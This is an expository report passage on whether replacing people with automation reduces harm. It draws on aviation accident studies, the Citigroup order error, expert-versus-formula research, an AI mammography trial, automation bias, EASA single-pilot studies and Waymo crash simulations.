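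Several factors can contribute to the same accident. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), whose members came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, manufacturers, a pilots' union and universities, reviewed accident reports as part of a study of cockpit automation. More than 60% of the accidents involved an error in flying the aircraft by hand. In more than half, the pilots had lost track of what the aircraft was doing and were not ready to take control, and 27% involved choosing the wrong autopilot mode. Because the study focused on automation, these percentages may not apply to all airline accidents.

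Some of the manual errors came after the autopilot or automatic throttle had disconnected, sometimes without the crew noticing. These were pilot errors, but the handover from the automation made them more likely. An aircraft without pilots would have no such handover, but its automation would have to handle the conditions in which today's autopilots disconnect.

### Accidents that pilots prevent

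The working group also studied flights that ended safely, using records from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights. Equipment malfunctions were a threat on 20% of these flights and in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed. They were a factor in 15% of the accidents. The group regards those major incidents as cases where pilots contained the malfunction, sometimes without a checklist for it.

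The one-in-five figure includes many minor faults, because the group defines a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margin. It does not mean that pilots saved one flight in five from crashing. Holbrook and colleagues restate the finding more strongly, as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention" on 20% of flights. The original wording supports the more modest conclusion that crews routinely deal with faults and that accident records contain only a few of them.

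In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River in New York. Investigators concluded that landing there gave the people on board the best chance of survival. They also credited the aircraft's software, which prevents the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the wings. The rescue is therefore clearer evidence for a crew and automation working together than for a pilot alone.

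Holbrook and colleagues looked for less dramatic examples by interviewing pilots and air traffic controllers and searching flight data. In one flight, the crew slowed the descent early and so avoided flying too fast at 1,000 feet. People don't normally report such actions, and those interviewed saw them as part of the job. Accident investigators have no reason to record them either, because they start work only after something has gone wrong.

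Pilots' adjustments are not always improvements. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at American airports, in which only 12.4% of flights fully kept to the height and route limits of the published procedure. Some crews may have been avoiding storms and others may have made mistakes, but analysts cannot tell which from the flight tracks alone.

### How missing rescues bias the comparison

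A small invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose that pilots' own errors cause 40 accidents in a million flights. Pilots also face dangerous hazards that they did not create, such as engine failures, and fail to contain ten of them. Investigators record 50 accidents, 80% of them due to pilot error, and it seems that removing the pilots would leave only ten. But this record is consistent with very different numbers of rescues:

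| Per million flights | Many rescues | Few rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous hazards | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hazards that pilots contain | 990 | 90 |
| Accidents from hazards | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents from pilots' own errors | 40 | 40 |
| Total accidents with pilots | 50 | 50 |
| Total accidents with a machine that contains 90% of hazards | 100 | 10 |

The machine in the table makes no errors of its own, but it still doubles the number of accidents in the case with many rescues. It would have to contain 95% of the hazards in that case just to match the pilots. In the other case, it prevents 80% of accidents.

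More generally, let H be the number of hazards, and let p and m be the shares that pilots and the machine contain. Let E and M be the accidents that each causes through its own errors. The machine is safer only if:

M + H(1 − m) < E + H(1 − p)

Accident records provide E and the product H(1 − p), but not H or p separately. To estimate those, researchers have to observe normal flights or give crews and machines the same faults in a simulator. They should also exclude from H any hazard that would disappear if the pilot were removed. For example, a crew that mishears an instruction and then corrects the mistake has made a rescue, but a machine that receives its instructions as data might never have needed one.

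### Citigroup's mistaken order

A trading error at Citigroup shows how a person's mistake and a system's design can combine. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but instead created one worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the order minute by minute.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked the basket's value on the screen, but the software calculated that figure with a price from an outside data feed, which was unavailable. The software used minus one in place of the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

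A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the software allowed traders to override, and clicked "OK" on a final window that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, before or during trading:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Limits on the size of individual orders blocked them | $248 billion |
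| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them during trading | $163 billion |
| They remained open until the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| The system sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

The London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket, though Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a limit would have stopped the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

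Human monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. The trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. A third team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, sent its warning 20 minutes after that. A European share index had meanwhile fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two British regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

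The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks in Britain, calls the typing mistake the immediate cause. It also criticises the controls that let the orders through, and notes that the regulator had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. If NHTSA's researchers had coded the event, they would probably have assigned the critical reason to the trader. But people will always occasionally type numbers into the wrong field, and a bank can plan for that. Citigroup added the missing limit 11 days later, without needing AI or removing the trader.

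The case is better evidence for automatic limits than for replacing traders, because simple automatic blocks provided most of the protection and the same person made the mistake and caught it. An automated trader would not type in the wrong field, but it could still act on a false price from a broken data feed, and trading software has caused large losses without any typing error.

### Current baselines and unreported errors

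The most reliable human benchmark for American roads is the death rate, 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, because deaths rarely go unrecorded. Records of less serious crashes are much less complete. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and some don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

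If half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, the true rates are two and one and a half times the recorded ones, respectively. A driverless fleet that reported every crash would appear twice as dangerous as human drivers even if it were equally safe, so careful comparisons adjust for underreporting. Underreporting makes people look safer than they are, but accident statistics also leave out the accidents people prevent, which has the opposite effect.

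Holbrook and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet at one in five million flights. That estimate predates their 2019 report, so it is only a rough guide to the risk today. Airline crashes are reported, but errors that end harmlessly often are not. For example, observers in the working group's study recorded unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway at the wrong speed or height. Airlines normally tell crews to abandon such an approach and try again, but crews did so only 3% of the time. The other 97% landed safely and so would not appear in accident records, although some exceeded a limit, such as by touching down slightly too far along the runway.

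In finance, the equivalent benchmark would be the number of mistaken orders per million, but outsiders see too few of the mistakes to calculate it. The Citigroup order became public because it reached the market and led to fines. If a bank's own controls stop a mistyped order, the bank may be the only one to know about it.

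## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

Unlike accident records, experiments can compare people and machines directly by giving both the same task. They can also test people and machines working together, which is how most organisations first use automation.

### Expert judgement and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. Either an expert weighed the facts about the person by judgement, or a fixed formula combined them. In almost all of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

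In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed similarly. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

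This is strong evidence that formulas rarely do worse than experts at such predictions, but weaker evidence that they do much better. Where the two are equally accurate, an organisation might still choose the formula to save money, but it could not claim that this reduces harm.

Meehl also described an exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken a leg, the colleague should overrule the formula because it doesn't take the injury into account. In practice, experts overrule formulas too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989), concluded that experts' wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. With yes-or-no predictions, overruling helps only if more than half of the corrections are right. If a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert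 reverses 20 of its answers but only eight of them correctly, the number of correct answers falls to 76.

The formulas in these studies used facts that somebody had already collected. Drivers and pilots have to notice the facts themselves, often within seconds, and a machine doing their work might fail to detect a pedestrian. Whether Meehl's result applies to driving and flying therefore depends on how often the machine misses something decisive that a person would have noticed.

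### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medicine, unlike driving and aviation, has a large randomised trial of AI in everyday practice. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI therefore replaced the second reading for most women, but a radiologist still read every examination.

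*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 for those working without it. The radiologists with AI also did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without.

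Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include those the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the standard double reading group (1.76 per 1,000).

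The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new procedure as no worse. They could not conclude that it reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was higher with the new procedure, at 80.5% against 73.8%.

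The trial is good evidence for removing one of two readers from most examinations. It did not test AI reading without a radiologist, and it used one AI system in part of one country. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or whether radiologists lose skill after years of working with the software.

### When the combination does worse

Adding a person to a machine does not always improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

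The effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

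The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. This may make the problem worse, because combining the two reduced performance most where the machine outperformed the person. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, but there are other ways to combine the two. In the Swedish trial, for example, the AI determined how many radiologists should read each examination.

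Later medical studies also suggest that it matters how people and machines are combined. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 6.5 percentage points higher, but not measurably better than GPT-4 alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a fixed rule to combine diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately. They found that mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models because the two made different mistakes. This method needs several independent answers, and a pilot in an emergency usually has no time to collect them, though a hospital often does.

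### How automation affects the people who supervise it

One reason that combining people and machines can disappoint is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simplified flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

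Professionals also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These experiments don't measure how often real systems make wrong suggestions. The Swedish radiologists were open to the same bias, but their screening results with AI were still at least as good as without it.

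People may also lose skills that they stop using. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

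This is a worrying fall, but the study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without AI. If the AI helps at all, either the loss of skill outweighed its help, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted such difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, whose main tasks are then to watch the machine and to take over when it fails. Even a motivated person struggles to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the situation, both of which fade while the machine does the work. Because operators get less practice as machines become more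 reliable, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument counts against supervised automation but doesn't show what should replace it. A company could automate less, train people more or remove the supervisor. Removing the supervisor is safer only if the machine can handle the failures the supervisor was there to handle.

### Letting one pilot sleep

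European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of the two sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, so that airlines need fewer pilots. This change, which they call extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), would depend heavily on one person supervising automation. A later step, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would leave one pilot on board for the whole flight.

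The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, led by the Dutch and German aerospace centres NLR and DLR, of whether these plans could offer an equivalent level of safety. To meet this aviation standard, a new arrangement must be shown to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Pilots already spend some time alone under EASA's guidance on "controlled rest", which lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The new plans would leave the other pilot alone for up to about 150 minutes.

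Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined 25 situations that can arise in cruise, from routine radio calls to engine failures. In many of them, the resting pilot cannot help at once. People are often slow and confused after waking, and earlier studies suggest that this state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds before losing the ability to act usefully. Zon and Roelen consider it unclear whether the resting pilot could wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

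The pilot at the controls might also fall ill or fall asleep. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen argue that any substitute for the second pilot must do about as well. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors can each detect some signs of incapacitation, but the researchers found no single instrument that detects them all. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late or miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

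How often this matters depends on the definition. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, give a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. They also surveyed European pilots and analysed 6,300 responses. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, the respondents noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, which is more than 4,000 times as often. (Their report gives the medical rate as 0.45 per 10 million hours, apparently by mistake, since it cites the same American study.)

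The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so many of these cases were probably tiredness. Even so, they suggest that pilots often watch over a colleague who is not fully alert, and they show that today's two-pilot crews are not always as alert as the comparison assumes. Longer rest might help, but Zon and Roelen could not determine whether the new plan would leave pilots better rested overall.

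A second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that replaces this check in general. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, but a pilot flying alone could not leave the seat for two and a half hours.

### What happened in the simulators

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, with each crew flying two scenarios. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest, without sleeping, while the other pilot flew alone. To represent sleep inertia, the returning captain was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after the wake-up call before acting or taking part in decisions.

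In one scenario, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon's airport. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a diversion was unavoidable. The pilots rated mental demand on a scale from 0 to 10, with a median of 3.0 while they were responsible for flying alone and 4.0 once the captain was back on duty.

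Zon and Roelen report that pilots who called for help early had a lower workload, but the ratings support this only weakly. The median for the period alone was 2.5 among the early callers and 4.2 among the others, but the mean was 3.9 in both groups because one early caller rated it 8.5. That caller's crew had chosen a nearby airport and had to descend steeply.

In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic, and a second failed just as the captain sat down again. Pilots gave the mental demand of flying alone a median rating of 7.9 out of 10, but ratings varied widely, with two pilots giving 10 and two giving 0.

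Some pilots made important decisions alone. In the sick-passenger scenario, one pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that its airport had closed, and found the mistake only when he reviewed the decision with the captain. In their descriptions of the individual scenarios, Niedermeier and Buch describe six cases in which the pilot chose to divert before the captain returned, and in two of them the crew later chose a different airport. In their summary, Niedermeier and Buch count eight cases and four changes, perhaps because they include decisions made while the captain was back in the seat but still had to wait.

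In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the waiting rule by entering data or joining in decisions too early. These captains had not been asleep, so they had little reason to feel impaired, but several pilots called the rule artificial. A safety argument that relies on captains sitting idle during an emergency is therefore weak.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, studied pilots who really slept. They planned to test ten crews twice each, but in ten months they could recruit only five, and tested each once. The pilots arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes on the face to record sleep.

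After 67 minutes, air traffic control told three crews that their destination airport had closed, so each captain woke the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned 150 minutes and faced the same fire 40 minutes afterwards, when the first officer was fully awake.

| Average time from the fire warning | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
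|---|---|---|
| Pressing the engine's fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clearing the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes on a step that Fischer and colleagues do not regard as time-critical. In one of the three crews whose rest ended early, the first officer did not feel fit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

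These results offer only limited reassurance. The pilots who slept had woken from light sleep, which probably causes less inertia than deep sleep, and inertia tends to affect accuracy more than speed. Fatigue among the pilots who stayed awake may have been a bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. But they had started the day short of sleep and could not drink coffee, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty throughout. Fischer and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

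### Not shown to be as safe, or shown to be less safe

In the EASA study, Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The study did not estimate the ratio of the accident rate with one pilot in cruise to the rate with two, so it did not show that one pilot is more dangerous than two. Researchers would need an upper limit for this ratio close to 1 to show that the new arrangement is about as safe, and a lower limit above 1 to show that it is less safe. The Swedish screening trial produced an interval for a ratio of this kind, with an upper limit of 1.18.

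Niedermeier and Buch acknowledge that their experiment could identify hazards but not measure how likely they were. It had too few crews for that. All three crews whose rest ended early dealt with the engine fire, but by the reasoning behind the zero-failure rule, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The experiment had no control group with both pilots on duty throughout, so its results don't show how often a normal crew would also have headed for the wrong airport.

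The study also did not test how well new automation could do the work of a pilot who leaves the cockpit. Manufacturers had said that the aircraft they have in mind would monitor the remaining pilot and help with failures, but they had not given the researchers details of how these systems work. The simulators reproduced existing Airbus cockpits, so EASA limits its conclusion on the project page to "the current cockpit design taken as a reference".

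The evidence suggests that removing the second pilot from today's cockpit would reduce safety. A second pilot can catch errors and notice fairly quickly if the other pilot becomes ill, and nothing in the existing cockpit fully replaces either function. This is a reasonable inference from the hazards, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. A regulator can refuse the change without that measurement, because the test of equivalent safety requires those who want the change to prove that it is safe.

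### One pilot for the whole flight

The case against having only one pilot for the whole flight is stronger. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck drew on the rest of the project, published research and experience with small aircraft, rather than new experiments. Regulators already allow one pilot in some small business jets, partly because a crash would kill fewer people. Safety standards for small aircraft are lower, so this permission does not show that the practice is safe enough for airliners.

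In American accident data from 1980 to 1989, charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely every time. The aircraft and operators also differed in other ways, so having a second pilot may not explain the whole difference. Automation has improved since then, and some small aircraft can now land themselves if a passenger presses a button.

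Aviation doctors build the second pilot into their calculations through the "1% rule". This rule accepts a pilot whose risk of incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so this is about one case per million hours. Roughly a tenth of flight time is close enough to the ground for a slow handover to be dangerous, and the rule assumes that the other pilot prevents a crash in 99 of every 100 such cases. The result is one fatal accident per billion hours:

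1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Without a second pilot, a machine has to provide the factor of 1/100. It would have to notice the problem almost instantly during take-off or landing, then choose an airport, fly there and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft would have to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly watch it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, the role Bainbridge thought people were least suited to.

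This weakens the case for single-pilot flight as a halfway stage. An aircraft that could fly safely without its pilot would already have most of the technology needed to fly with no pilot on board, and the remaining pilot would be useful mainly for rare decisions after long periods of boredom. The EASA project ran no experiments to test whether such an aircraft would be safer with that pilot on board.

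A pilot on the ground could take over some of the second pilot's work, much as remote staff assist driverless taxis. One person would supervise several flights and give full attention to any that needed help. But the radio link would have to be reliable and secure against attack, and the person on the ground could be bored for hours before a sudden emergency. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would mean less divided attention, but it wouldn't save any staff.

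### Technology that could change the result

EASA describes a future "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation. The simulator studies suggest other useful functions. Several pilots wanted software that checks the weather and landing distance and then recommends an airport. Such software might have caught the mistake at Lisbon. Automatically transferring fault data into the landing calculation would remove another source of error. An aircraft that descends by itself after losing cabin pressure would also help, although the resting pilot would still need an oxygen mask within seconds.

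EASA wants to gather experience with monitoring systems on normal two-pilot flights first. Researchers could then compare a system with a human colleague on the same flight, and count the problems it misses and its false alarms. But a pilot with a colleague in the next seat may behave differently from one who has been alone for two hours. To measure that difference, researchers would also need simulator trials in which crews face the same emergencies in the new cockpit with one pilot on duty and with two.

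## Simulated crashes and scenario tests

In simulation, a developer can put driving software through the same dangerous situation thousands of times without risking a life. Simulation is the main source of evidence about rare and severe crashes before a driverless car carries passengers, because road tests reveal little about deaths until they cover hundreds of millions of miles. The strength of that evidence depends on which situations the developer includes and how closely the simulated road matches a real one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats neither simulation nor road driving as enough on its own.

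### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) examines whether Waymo's software would have avoided real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran driverless taxis. The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017, obtained records for 92 from public agencies, and dropped one of those because the road had changed. An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, the vehicle's data recorder. The engineers did not know that Waymo would run the simulations, so they had no reason to favour its software.

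The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with the software, either the initiator, whose unexpected action began the crash, or the responder, who had to react to it. They replaced only drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on roads that Waymo had mapped and that had speed limits of 45 mph or less. This left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders to replace.

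Waymo's software obeys speed limits, so if the original driver was speeding, the software would reach the junction later and might miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the software's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They started it too far away for its sensors to detect the other vehicle, and then let it drive normally. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

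| Role given to the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, another vehicle turned left across its path, and the software braked too late to avoid the crash but reduced the impact. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best of these cases, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or mitigated every crash in the 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist.

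The 100% figure is good evidence that the software does not repeat the errors of the human drivers who initiated these crashes. Most of them had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap, and a car can avoid those crashes simply by not doing the same. But crashes between human drivers do not include any caused by errors that only software would make, such as the Cruise car's failure to detect the pedestrian beneath it.

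The 82% figure is more informative because somebody else created the danger. The software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes as responder, and in 20 of those 32 it needed no emergency braking or swerving, usually because it had slowed down early. If the 39 cases were a random sample of similar conflicts, the 95% range for the true success rate would be about 67% to 91%. Waymo's later crash rates on real roads were well below its human benchmark, which is consistent with this result.

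The other road user in each simulation never reacted, even if the real one had braked. This generally makes the test harder, since drivers often brake before an impact. Other simplifications make it easier. The records rarely showed where other traffic was, so the simulated car could usually brake or swerve without endangering anyone else, and no passing vehicles blocked its view. The simulations also leave out crashes that might happen because people misjudge what a driverless car will do.

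### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Drivers in fatal crashes are a weak standard of comparison because many were drunk or otherwise impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, which Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict").

The model needs a realistic reaction time. A fixed figure would not work, because people respond faster to a sudden threat than to one that develops slowly. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a further difficulty, which is that real traffic often provides no clear moment at which to start the clock. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo dealt with both problems by treating a reaction as a change of belief. A driver first expects the car ahead to keep moving, then sees evidence against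 this, and acts once enough of it has built up. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence begins (T₁) and ends (T₂), and predict the driver's reaction with a straight line:

response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

They estimate a and b from recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. Drivers respond faster when the interval is short, as when a car shoots out of a side street, than when it is longer, as when a car ahead slows gradually. People mark T₁ and T₂ by hand under written rules, so the benchmark involves some judgement.

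Once it responds, the model brakes hard, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds. The researchers simulated braking alone and braking with a swerve to either side.

Sixteen of the Chandler simulations required an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's software avoided 12 of these crashes and the model avoided 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. In all six crashes that the model failed to avoid, the software either avoided the collision or had a lower injury risk, mainly because it reacted sooner, and a car at 45 mph travels two metres in a tenth of a second.

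This model sets a higher standard than the average driver, whose record includes trips made while drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no real driver performs at the model's level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away. In Waymo's regular tests, the model is also scored on the best of its three manoeuvres, whereas a person has to choose one. It also takes over from Waymo's software at the start of the conflict, so it benefits if the software was already driving cautiously.

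But the test is harder only for emergency reactions. A car could match the model driver in every conflict and still create more conflicts than people do, for example by stopping unexpectedly. Waymo also decides how strict the benchmark is by changing the constant a. It uses a model driver that reacts faster for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

### Thousands of staged emergencies

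The Chandler crashes are too few to cover every situation a taxi might encounter. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios. Its engineers based them on crash databases, the company's own driving records and scenes staged on a test track. In one scenario a pedestrian jumps from the back of a delivery truck, and in another a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing and enters the car's path.

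The software had to do at least as well as the attentive-driver model on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and it passed. The grouping guards against what Koopman calls risk hot spots, which a good overall score could hide. The test does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so its results cannot be converted into a crash rate. It also excludes sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately.

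Numerical test results can be interpreted in different ways. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked hard where the old release had passed close by. Waymo considered this more cautious and made no changes, since the software still met the standard. Waymo's judgement may well have been right, but someone who saw only the collision counts would have concluded that the car had become less safe.

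### Back-testing in finance

Trading firms back-test a program by running it on recorded market data and calculating what it would have earned or lost. Back-testing costs little and can cover years of trading, including past crises, in a few hours. Its main weakness is that recorded market data does not react to the program's orders.

Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at $10.00 and another 1,000 at each cent above that, and the program buys 5,000. A simple back-test prices all 5,000 at $10.00, for a total of $50,000. In a real market the program would pay from $10.00 up to $10.04, for a total of $50,100. A better back-test can calculate this cost correctly from the recorded offers, but it then returns to the recorded prices as if the purchase had never happened. In a real market, sellers might have raised their prices, and other programs might have started buying too. If the program buys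 whenever prices rise, its first purchase could trigger a second. A program can therefore make steady profits in a back-test and still destabilise a real market. The problem is much smaller for a firm that places small orders in a busy market.

Driving simulations based on recorded traffic have the same problem. When a test driver takes over from Waymo's software, the company simulates what the car would have done otherwise. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a recorded car behind may overlap with the simulated car because the recorded car still follows its original path. Waymo therefore models how the other driver would have reacted. A market simulation can include artificial traders for the same purpose, but the result depends on assumptions about the behaviour of many competing firms.

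Repeated back-tests can also mislead. If a firm tries 100 worthless strategies, about five will pass a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the firm may launch those five. Developers run a similar risk if they keep adjusting driving software to the same crashes, which is why Scanlon and colleagues warn against judging Waymo's system on the Chandler cases alone.

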